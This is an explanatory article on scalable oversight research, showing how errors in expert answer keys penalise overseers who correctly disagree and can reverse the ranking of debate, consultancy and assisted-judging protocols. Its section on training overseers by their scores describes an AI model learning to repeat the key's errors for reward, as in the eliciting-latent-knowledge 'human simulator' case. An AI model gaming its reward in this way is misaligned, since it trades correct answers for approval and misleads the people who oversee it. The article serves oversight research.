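# Overseers scored as wrong for correctly disagreeing with a flawed answer key

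## Scoring an AI-assisted judge against an expert answer key

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. It matters because developers train AI systems on people's judgements of their work, and a system that wins approval for wrong answers learns to give more of them. Most proposed solutions give the supervisor AI help, and researchers compare them by experiment. An overseer, who may be a person, an AI system or a person working with one, answers a set of questions, and the experimenters count how many answers match an answer key written by experts. This count is a useful measure as long as the experts know better than the overseer, but when the overseer correctly disagrees with the key, the experimenters count the correct answer as a mistake.

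### Sandwiching

To test whether people can supervise an AI system on questions they cannot answer themselves, researchers need questions that experts can answer. Otherwise nobody could judge how well the supervision worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the outcome at the end. Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

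Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with medical advice. They ask whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Their actual experiment was more modest, and they graded it with the recorded answers from existing test sets, which are available for many tasks, instead of using experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the same substitution. This saves a great deal of time and money, but a recorded answer stays the same until somebody thinks to re-examine it, while an expert who meets an unexpected answer can ask for the reasoning behind it and change her mind.

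Bowman and colleagues used two test sets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. Working alone, participants matched the answer key on 57% of the MMLU questions and 49% of the QuALITY questions. With a chat assistant they reached 75% and 77%, about ten points above the assistant's best scores alone. These results were still well below the published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for human experts, whose knowledge the key represented.

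Bowman and colleagues' design needs overseers who lack the knowledge being tested, so the researchers left two of their ten recruits out of the analysis. Unaided, those two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other recruits and above the model's best results. Excluding them was reasonable in 2022, when such people were outliers.

### Four protocols

A protocol is a procedure an overseer follows to reach a judgement. In the simplest protocol, unaided judging, the overseer reads the question and the possible answers and picks one. Experimenters use it as a baseline because a protocol that adds a powerful AI system should at least beat the overseer working alone.

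An overseer with an AI assistant stays in charge of the inquiry. Bowman's participants could chat with the model however they liked, and could restart the conversation when they suspected it had said something false. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, in a new conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. The weakness was that participants sometimes accepted confident false claims that they had little means of checking.

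In consultancy, a single AI system (the consultant) argues for one answer while the overseer asks it questions. The experimenters usually assign that answer and make it the wrong one half of the time, but an "open" variant lets the consultant choose. In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's case, and the overseer reads the exchange and decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a version of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. The debaters argued for three rounds under a strict word limit, and a software tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

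A consultant defending a wrong answer has a strong incentive to hide the passage that would reveal the error, and nobody else in the conversation will point it out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper that summarises these experiments, attributes many of the human judges' errors under consultancy to evidence hidden in this way.

Debate's lead over consultancy has held up well, but its lead over unaided judging has not. With language models as judges, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, they found that debate had a small advantage over unaided judging or none. Differences of a few points are common in this work, and a faulty answer key can add or take away that much.

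### How a key is written, and how it goes wrong

For the simplest answer key, one person writes each question and records the answer. Other keys come from a vote. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the key. For a more rigorous key, a panel of other experts tries the question or checks the author's answer, and the researchers may discard anything the panel disputes. For example, Khan and colleagues kept only the QuALITY questions for which every annotator with unlimited reading time had chosen the key's answer and rated the question unambiguous.

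Taking the majority vote of several experts makes an answer key more accurate on questions that most experts get right, and less accurate on questions that most get wrong. Suppose each of three raters is right with probability *p*, independently of the other two. The majority is then right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.972, so the vote removes most of the raters' individual errors. But on a question that most experts get wrong, because they learned the same outdated fact or fall for the same trap, *p* may be 0.3, and the majority is then right only 22% of the time.

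Some errors in an answer key are simple slips, where the question's author reasons correctly but records the wrong letter, or part of a question goes missing from the file. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to human participants, and in their pilots they found recurring formatting errors. The test's maintainers then fixed the most systematic of these. Other answers were correct when the author wrote them but have since become false. Ambiguous wording is a different kind of fault, because a competent reader may interpret the question differently from its author.

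An answer key can also be wrong because its author doesn't know enough, especially on the questions researchers most want, those at the edge of what anyone knows. Checking such a question properly can take as long as answering it. Reviewers who lack that time can let wrong answers through, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be extremely hard for language models. Its expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the company FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature.

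Stanford AI Lab researchers sort flawed test questions into types, which include ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading issues. A grading issue can arise when the key and the answer are both right but the scoring program fails to match them, perhaps because one is written as "0.5" and the other as "1/2". Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason researchers favour them for oversight experiments.

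### Three disagreements with the same score

An invented example shows how an error in the answer key affects a score. In March 2023 an astronomer writes the question: "Which planet has more known moons, Jupiter or Saturn?" Jupiter has 92 known moons at the time and Saturn has 83, so she records "Jupiter" as the answer. A colleague checks the figures and approves the entry. Two months later astronomers announce dozens of new moons of Saturn, bringing its total to 145, but nobody updates the test.

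Three years later, an experimenter includes the question in a set of 100. An overseer with an AI assistant asks it for both counts and when each was last revised, then answers "Saturn". The scoring program compares this with the key's answer, "Jupiter", and records a zero. A second overseer, working unaided, half remembers an old headline, answers "Jupiter" and gets a point. If the two do equally well on the other 99 questions, the assisted overseer's true accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) is one percentage point higher than the unaided overseer's, but her scored accuracy (the share that match the key) is one percentage point lower. In an experiment like Bowman's, where participants saw the key's answer after each question, she would also have seen "Jupiter" given as the correct answer, and might have trusted a sound method less the next time.

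An answer that differs from the key is a dissent. The word leaves open who is right, and so does the data. Each of these three dissents would leave the same line in a results file:

| Question | Key | Overseer | Score | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet has the greater mass? | Jupiter | Saturn | 0 | The key |
| Which planet has more known moons? | Jupiter | Saturn | 0 | The overseer |
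| Which planet has the larger system of moons? | Jupiter | Saturn | 0 | Both have a case: Saturn's moons are more numerous, Jupiter's are heavier |

The zero for the question about mass should stand. The experimenter should correct the key's entry about known moons and rescore every overseer who took that question, including those who gained a point by agreeing with the error. The question about the larger system has no single right answer. Changing its key from "Jupiter" to "Saturn" would only replace one arbitrary choice with another, so the experimenter has to rewrite the question, accept both answers or drop it.

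An overseer who correctly disagrees with a flawed answer key gets the same score as one who is simply wrong. The overseer's confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a confident overseer may still be wrong. Even ten overseers who dissent in the same way are weak evidence against the key if they consulted the same assistant, because they may all have repeated its mistake. Someone has to re-examine the question using evidence from outside the experiment.

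### Overseers who approach the key's authors

Errors in the answer key hardly matter when the overseer is weak. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 two-option questions, and an overseer is right 60% of the time on both the sound questions and the flawed ones. The overseer will disagree with the key 41 times, wrongly on 38 of the 95 sound questions and correctly on three of the other five. An experimenter who counts every disagreement as a mistake is right about 38 of the 41, and the scored accuracy is 59%, compared with a true accuracy of 60%.

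A second overseer, scored against the same key, is right on 93 of the 95 sound questions and on all five of the others. This overseer disagrees with the key seven times and is correct in five of those cases, so the scored accuracy is 93% and the true accuracy is 98%. A perfect overseer would score 95%, while one who matched the key on every question, including its five errors, would score 100%. As overseers make fewer mistakes of their own, the key's errors account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong, and past a certain level of skill they account for most of them.

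AI models have reached that range on several well-known tests. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results for September 2026, the best model matched the key on 95.45% of a set of graduate-level science questions, so an overseer who works with such a model starts close to the maximum score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Stanford AI Lab researchers report 88 flawed questions. After they revised the set, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest in the ranking.

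Using harder questions doesn't prevent flawed answer keys, because the questions are also hard for the people who write the key. FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. Reviewers with AI help had found faults that the first round of expert vetting missed, so their judgment on those problems was more accurate than the key.

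*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes a related ceiling in tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as repairing software. It calls the answer key the most expensive and least verifiable part of such a test, and points out that work that beats the reference solution scores no higher than work that just passes. An overseer who correctly disagrees with a question's single recorded answer fares worse, because they lose the point.

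Better answer keys would help, but writing them takes better experts, or far more time from the same ones. Dong and colleagues cite two 2026 analyses arguing that such keys become too expensive or impossible to write once models are more capable than the people writing them. Jain and colleagues likewise expect expert labels for oversight research to become harder to collect, and think researchers may need new ways to produce them once nobody can tell an AI system's ratings from an expert's.

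## When the better protocol gets the lower score

Over a whole test, lost points like the one for "Saturn" can give a protocol that produces more correct answers a lower score than one that produces fewer. Whether this happens depends on how many of the key's answers are wrong and how often each protocol's overseers give those same wrong answers.

### True accuracy and scored accuracy

Let *e* be the share of questions on which the key is wrong. Three more numbers describe an overseer: *a* is how often she is correct where the key is right, *b* is how often she is correct where the key is wrong, and *m* is how often she gives the key's wrong answer there. Her true accuracy, *T*, counts her correct answers on both kinds of question:

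*T* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*

Her scored accuracy, *S*, counts her matches with the key. Where the key is right, matching it and being correct are the same thing, so the first term stays as it was. Where the key is wrong, she can match it only by repeating its error:

*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

Subtracting one from the other gives

*S* − *T* = *e*(*m* − *b*)

Her score is too high if she repeats the key's errors more often than she corrects them, and too low if she corrects them more often. Her skill on the sound questions doesn't affect how far off her score is.

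Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that a model's agreement with human labels can't exceed its true accuracy, provided that where the label is wrong the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. To test that condition on questions whose answers were known for certain, they generated pictures full of shapes and asked people which shape was the most common. On the pictures that people got wrong, the stronger of two image-recognition models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But a person who miscounts triangles and a program that detects them probably won't tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, whereas an overseer who studied the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key may well repeat their errors, so the condition may fail for her. Xu and colleagues recommend checking it on a small set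 of questions with known answers.

### A reversed ranking

A hypothetical test has 1,000 questions with two options each, and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. That is a lower rate of faults than reviewers reported for FrontierMath or for the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Protocol X might be an overseer working from standard textbooks, and Protocol Y the same overseer with an AI assistant that searches newer research.

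| | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of the 900 questions with a right key | 855 | 864 |
| Correct, of the 100 questions with a wrong key | 20 | 70 |
| Repeats the key's error, of the same 100 | 80 | 30 |
| True accuracy (*T*) | 87.5% | 93.4% |
| Scored accuracy (*S*) | 93.5% | 89.4% |

On the 100 flawed questions, Y is right wherever X is right, and on 50 more. It is also slightly better on the other 900. Yet it scores 4.1 points lower, so an experimenter who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the assistant did harm.

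With two options, an overseer who misses a question with a wrong key must have chosen the key's answer, so *m* = 1 − *b*. Write Δ*a* and Δ*b* for Y's advantage over X in *a* and *b*. Then

Y's lead in true accuracy = (1 − *e*)Δ*a* + *e*Δ*b*

Y's lead in scored accuracy = (1 − *e*)Δ*a* − *e*Δ*b*

In the example these come to 0.9 + 5.0 = 5.9 points and 0.9 − 5.0 = −4.1 points. Y is truly better and scores lower exactly when

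*e*Δ*b* > |(1 − *e*)Δ*a*|

The absolute value covers two cases. If Y is also better on the sound questions, as here, its advantage on the flawed questions must be large enough to cancel that lead in the scores. If Y is worse on the sound questions, its advantage on the flawed questions must be large enough to make it the better protocol overall.

The reversal can happen with less extreme numbers. If Y were correct on only 30 of the flawed questions instead of 70, it would still score one question lower than X while being right on 19 more. With *a* and *b* as in the table, errors on about 2% of the key's questions would be enough to give X the higher score.

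### When the order survives

Many errors in a key do no such harm. Suppose an overseer is equally likely to be right whether or not the key is wrong, as she might be if the errors were random typing slips. Then *a* and *b* both equal *T*, and with two options

*S* = (1 − *e*)*T* + *e*(1 − *T*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*T*

With a tenth of the key wrong, the score is 0.1 + 0.8*T*. Two protocols with the true accuracies of X and Y would score 80.0% and 84.7%, so they would be in the right order but 4.7 points apart instead of 5.9. The order stays right as long as *e* is below one half.

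Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove the general version for any number of options, assuming that every question is equally likely to be mislabeled and that each wrong answer is equally likely to be recorded. When they scrambled 36% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits and trained an image classifier on them, its scored and true accuracies fell almost exactly on the predicted line. They also prove that no other pattern of errors preserves the ranking for every set of models and every dataset. In one demonstration, with 42% of labels wrong in a lopsided pattern, they compared decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests. The tree that scored best on the flawed labels had a true accuracy 18% lower than the most accurate tree's.

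The results for neural networks were more reassuring. Toner and Storkey used flawed labels to decide when to stop training, and in 93% of their settings this worked about as well as using clean labels, even where theory didn't guarantee it. The 2020 paper *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* proves that, under a common type of label error, the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on the flawed labels also has the highest accuracy on the correct ones.

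Neither result does much to protect an oversight experiment from a flawed answer key. The 2020 proof concerns the best possible classifier, but experimenters compare two imperfect protocols. Both papers also assume that the correct label is still the one most likely to be recorded, which is false for questions that most experts get wrong.

### Errors in common with the key

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) simulated such comparisons in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. They examined how much the tests differed in sensitivity (the share of ill people a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). In realistic conditions, the imperfect reference distorted these differences only modestly. The bias was strong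 only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not.

Protocols X and Y are close to that situation. X is wrong on 5% of the questions where the key is right and 80% of those where the key is wrong, while Y is wrong on 4% and 30%. Both make more errors where the key is wrong, as one would expect if those questions are harder, but X makes far more than Y.

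In medicine, shared errors often come from a shared mechanism. Two blood tests for the same protein will both miss a patient whose protein level is low for an unrelated reason, such as obesity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects only half of infected patients and the new test detects 80%. The new test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4.

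Menten and Lesaffre also found that odds ratios were distorted more than plain differences, even when the errors were uncorrelated. Y's odds of being right are about 2.0 times X's based on their true accuracies, but only 1.4 times based on the compressed scores of 84.7% and 80.0% that the formula for independent errors gives. Experimenters who suspect their answer key is flawed would do better to report differences in percentage points.

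*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that shared errors distort the scores of AI models. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions, taking one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. Models weaker than the key model scored too high, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the key had the same mistake, while stronger models scored too low, because they got no credit for correctly answering questions the key had wrong. Some of the largest increases were for models from the same company as the key model. The study measured true accuracy with MMLU's published answers, which also contain errors, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But the pattern is the one that *S* − *T* = *e*(*m* − *b*) predicts, and it suggests that an AI-assisted overseer could gain unearned points if a related model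 helped to write the key.

### How many dissents are right

With two options, an overseer dissents correctly on a share *eb* of all questions and wrongly on a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). The share of her dissents that are right is therefore

*eb* / [*eb* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

Under Protocol X, 20 of 65 dissents (31%) are right. Under Protocol Y, 70 of 106 (66%) are right, so an experimenter who counts all of Y's dissents as mistakes misjudges about two-thirds of them.

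The share passes one half when *eb* is greater than (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). Adding (1 − *e*)*a* to both sides gives *T* > 1 − *e*, where 1 − *e* is the accuracy of the key. So most of an overseer's dissents are right exactly when she is more accurate than the key. In the example, the key is 90% accurate, so X falls below that threshold at 87.5% and Y exceeds it at 93.4%.

An experimenter can't tell from *S* alone which side of the line an overseer is on. X has the higher score but the less trustworthy dissents. An overseer who repeated all the key's errors could score 99%, and all of her dissents would be wrong.

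Agreement between many different overseers is more informative, at least when it is nearly unanimous. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 language models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models agreed on an answer that the key counted as wrong. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But these were only seven of more than 12,000 questions, and weaker agreement is much less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, though the key could also be wrong on some of those questions.

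### Four options

With four options, an overseer can be wrong on a flawed question without matching the key, because two other answers are also wrong. The formulas for *T* and *S* still hold, but *m* may now be smaller than 1 − *b*. X gains fewer points from its mistakes, and the number depends on how often its wrong answers match the key.

If wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them match the key. Kim and colleagues found more clustering than that. When two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided. Here is what Protocols X and Y would score at different rates of clustering, with *a* and *b* unchanged:

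| Wrong answers that match the key's error | X's score | Y's score | X's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (chance) | 88.2% | 87.4% | 0.8 points |
| 60% (Kim and colleagues) | 90.3% | 88.2% | 2.1 points |
| 87% (the Colombian law test) | 92.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |
| All (as with two options) | 93.5% | 89.4% | 4.1 points |

Y's true lead is 5.9 points in every row. The 60% and 87% measure how often AI models agree with one another, and overseers could fall for a human expert's error more or less often than that. Still, extra options reduce the problem but don't remove it, and writers of multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting.

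The share of dissents that are right also falls, because some dissents are now wrong answers to questions where the key is also wrong. In general the share is *eb* / (1 − *S*), which is 17% for X and 56% for Y when errors are evenly spread.

If the answer can be any number or phrase, *m* may be close to zero, and the better protocol then scores lower only if it is worse on the sound questions. Y would lead X by 86.4% to 85.5%, which is the right order but a small fraction of the real gap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in AI training, describes a case in which a model's most common answer to each question served as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of those answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most of the answers being scored were wrong, deserved no reward, and rarely matched a wrong key. This would help a skilled overseer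 less, because a skilled overseer often gives the correct answer where the key is wrong.

### Choosing and training overseers by their scores

In the two-option example, a developer who chooses the higher-scoring protocol picks X and gets 59 fewer correct answers per 1,000. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) warns that developers can make the same mistake when choosing between image classifiers if label errors are common.

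Training on the scores can do more damage, because it changes the overseer. Suppose the overseer in Protocol Y is an AI model and each match with the key earns it a reward. Its 70 correct answers on the flawed questions earn nothing. If it learns to give the key's answer on all 70, its scored accuracy rises from 89.4% to 96.4% while its true accuracy falls from 93.4% to 86.4%. A model earns the most reward by predicting the key's answers, whether or not they are correct.

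*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this incentive in a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. Its developers train a "reporter" on human answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. The reporter might learn to pass on the system's own information, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. If the human answers contain even one mistake, training favours the reporter that predicts people, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, partly because they thought developers could find ways to keep all errors out of the training data. That is plausible for easy questions, but reviewers have found faults in expert-written tests, which makes it doubtful for hard ones.

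How much a model learns from a flawed key depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, draws on earlier work showing that even substantial random label error leaves the best solution unchanged. Errors concentrated where the model already fails, however, reinforce its failures. A model can learn nothing from a typo that applies beyond that one question, but it can win points across a whole subject by learning a rule such as "give the older textbook's answer". Patterned errors are common in practice, according to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that AI-written labels can introduce more of them.

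In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment with a deliberately flawed reward. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and it sometimes earned more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting it. After training, its rate of wrongly accepting answers was 48%, almost the same as before. In other runs, they told the model during training how easily swayed its evaluator was, then described a strict evaluator when they tested it. The rate fell to 22% on average, although in three of the nine runs the model kept the habit of accepting wrong answers. This approach needs someone who knows how reliable the feedback is, and the users of a flawed key usually don't know where it is wrong.

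Models don't copy every error they are taught. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained large language models on labels written by smaller ones. The large models agreed with the small ones more often than the small ones were right, which means they copied some mistakes, but they copied fewer as their size increased. The paper cautions that this may be too optimistic a guide to human supervision, because its large models had no special practice at imitating small ones. Future models that learn from human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including where an expert is likely to go wrong.

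## How oversight experiments have handled disputed answers

Experimenters can deal with doubtful answers before an experiment, by having more experts check the answer key, or afterwards, by finding out who was right when an overseer disagreed with the key. Most have relied on checking beforehand and then scored every remaining disagreement as the overseer's mistake.

### Checking the key before the experiment

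David Rein and colleagues built the graduate-level science test GPQA in 2023, partly as material for oversight research. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field, called validators, tried to answer them. Each validator then read the question writer's explanation and could concede a mistake. Accounts of GPQA usually put the validators' accuracy at 65%, or 74% after leaving out clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

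Reconsidering could only raise that figure, because only validators who had disagreed with the author had anything to concede. A validator who matched the key by guessing, or because she shared the author's misconception, was still counted as correct and had no reason to look again. The 74% therefore measures how often experts ended up agreeing with the key and doesn't estimate how often the key is right.

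For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 new validators, most with PhDs, review the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's strictest subset. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the new validators disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had also expressed doubt. Seven may be an undercount, since the new validators worked from a version of the question writer's explanation. The top AI model score in September 2026, 95.45%, corresponds to nine misses out of 198, so if the seven disputed questions are among them, most of that model's apparent mistakes are open to question.

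The GPQA questions are one of five datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of worked solutions, some correct and some with known errors, for testing whether overseers can find the flaws. The researchers handled disputes differently across datasets. A university lecturer in computer science made the final decision on 32 programming problems where two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. In a set of arguments about law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language with a formal grammar), at least two experts reviewed every sentence. If only one of them found a problem, the researchers left the sentence out of the scoring, which removed 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%).

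The medical questions produced the most disagreement. Two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, typically taking about half an hour. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong, or whether British-trained doctors were applying different standards to American questions, so they reported results only for the other 222.

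This 30% rate of disagreement isn't typical of medical exams, because the researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 would miss 80% of them according to the key. Questions that a capable model "misses" are more likely to have a wrong key. The clinicians could also see GPT-4's answers, which may have swayed them. After the researchers told them partway through that the model did badly on these questions, one clinician's agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' barely changed.

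Dropping disputed questions makes the key more accurate, but it also removes questions on which an overseer might know better than the experts. If reviewers found and dropped all 100 flawed questions in the earlier example, Protocol Y would score 96% and Protocol X 95%. Y would correctly rank above X, but its lead would be one point, compared with 5.9 points over the whole test.

### Scoring dissents as mistakes

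In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from an AI chatbot's replies to users. Three trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became its label, even when they split two to one. The researchers checked some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate. They then scored a participant's rating as correct only if it matched the label. Participants could rate a sentence "disputed" if they thought the evidence conflicted, but the analysis counted this as "inaccurate".

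An AI fact-checker alone scored 87.7%, and the majority vote of unaided participants scored 80.6%. The best result, 91.3%, came from combining AI and human ratings. This method used the AI's rating where the AI was confident. For the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure, it used the majority vote of participants who had seen the web evidence the AI had gathered but not its conclusions.

A fairly small number of wrong labels could cancel the combination's lead over the AI. The two methods give identical ratings on the other 1,638 sentences, so wrong labels there affect both scores equally. On the 280, the assisted participants matched the key on about 67 more sentences than the AI did. Because there are only two possible labels, correcting a wrong one that the participants matched and the AI did not would take a point from the combination and give one to the AI. Thirty-four such errors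 would therefore be enough to cancel the lead, if no other labels were wrong.

That is 12% of the 280, which is not an implausible rate for the hardest sentences in the set. But some wrong labels would probably be on sentences where the participants disagreed with the key and the AI matched it. So the combination's lead is probably real, but less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because they treat every label as correct.

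Wrong labels cause a subtler problem for the study's measure of over-reliance, or trusting the AI too much. Jain and colleagues looked at the sentences that the AI got wrong and compared participants who had its help with participants who didn't. If the assisted participants did worse, the study recorded over-reliance. It recorded under-reliance when participants erred on sentences that the AI got right. In both cases "right" and "wrong" meant matching or not matching the key, so a wrong label reverses the meaning of what a participant does:

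| AI's verdict, where the label is wrong | Participant | How the study counts it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows the AI | Misled by the AI | Rightly persuaded |
| Correct | Rejects the AI's verdict | Resisted a mistake | Missed a correction |
| Same error as the label | Follows the AI | Trusted it appropriately | Misled by the AI |
| Same error as the label | Rejects the AI's verdict | Trusted it too little | Resisted a mistake |

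The AI disagreed with the answer key on about 111 of the 280 difficult sentences. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of these, and the AI's reasoning is so convincing that the share of participants giving the key's wrong answer falls from 60% to 10%. If nothing changes on the other 91 sentences, participants' recorded accuracy over the 111 drops by nine percentage points. The study would report over-reliance even though every participant who changed their answer switched to the correct one.

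The actual drop was larger. When participants saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict, their odds of matching the key on these sentences roughly halved, which corresponds to a fall from about 61% to about 45%. On the assumptions above, about a third of the 111 labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely, so participants probably did trust the AI too much, but wrong labels may explain part of the fall.

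The choice between forms of assistance is more exposed to this error. Jain and colleagues favoured showing evidence alone, because it helped participants when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Wrong labels bias that comparison in favour of assistance that doesn't change people's opinions, because they penalise an assistant for persuading people of a correct answer that the labels mark as wrong. Better labels would show which form of assistance works best, but the researchers suspect that there may already be no good way to get them in subjects such as moral reasoning.

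The same problem can arise whenever researchers sort questions by whether the AI was right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with *FindTheFlaws*, sorted questions this way. It gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, chosen so that a language model's own answers matched the key on exactly three of the four. After talking to the model, participants scored 71%, below the model's 75%. Participants who had first read AI-written arguments for both options did no better overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had missed.

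The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which the participant's final answer matched the key but the model's original answer didn't. In 40 of these, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. This is useful evidence about how people resist a mistaken AI, provided the key is right. If the key was wrong, a participant who sensibly followed the model would be counted as a failure and left out of the 72.

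Plain errors are probably rare in keys of this kind. When experts reviewed a set of questions on the same subjects for *FindTheFlaws*, the main reviewers always judged the official answer the better of the two options. A second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of 48 questions, saying neither option was grammatical, but that wouldn't make the other option correct.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's 2022 experiment. On the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to match the key. The researchers suggest that many participants did well by answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. People may also have asked more about the harder questions, where they would have scored lower anyway. Any participant whose questioning led to a correct answer that the key marked wrong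 would add to the same pattern.

Experiments on changes of mind use the answer key twice, to score a judge's answer before and after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. Among judges who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. A switch from a true answer to a false one counts as harmful in this study, so an error in the key would cause a helpful switch to be scored as harmful.

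*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 human judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true statement in each pair. They also classed judges as "grounded" or "erroneous" according to their initial beliefs about the general topic, so if the researchers were mistaken about a topic, they would put judges in the wrong group before the debate began. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and didn't improve after consultancies. There could still be a gain of about 16 points if several answers in the key were wrong, but errors would more easily distort a comparison between the two groups of judges.

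### Bad questions among debate judges' mistakes

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, looked directly for faults in the answer key. People, most of them from a university debating team, argued over QuALITY questions in front of a judge who couldn't read the story. Judges chose the key's answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers then recorded the causes of every mistake the judges made. They found a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer in the key, in 13% of the debates and 4% of the consultancies that judges got wrong.

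These percentages correspond to three debates out of 24 and one consultancy out of 25. Leaving out the four cases would raise debate's accuracy to 86.1% and consultancy's to 74.7%, and widen debate's lead from 10.4 points to 11.4. Bad questions lowered debate's score slightly more, as one would expect for the better protocol, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers looked for bad questions only where the judge had disagreed with the key, so a judge who matched a wrong key kept the point.

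After each debate, whether or not the judge had chosen the key's answer, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the whole story, to rate how likely that answer was to be correct. The debaters rated it as arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. Their ratings aren't entirely independent, because they had already seen the key's answer and one of each pair had just argued against it.

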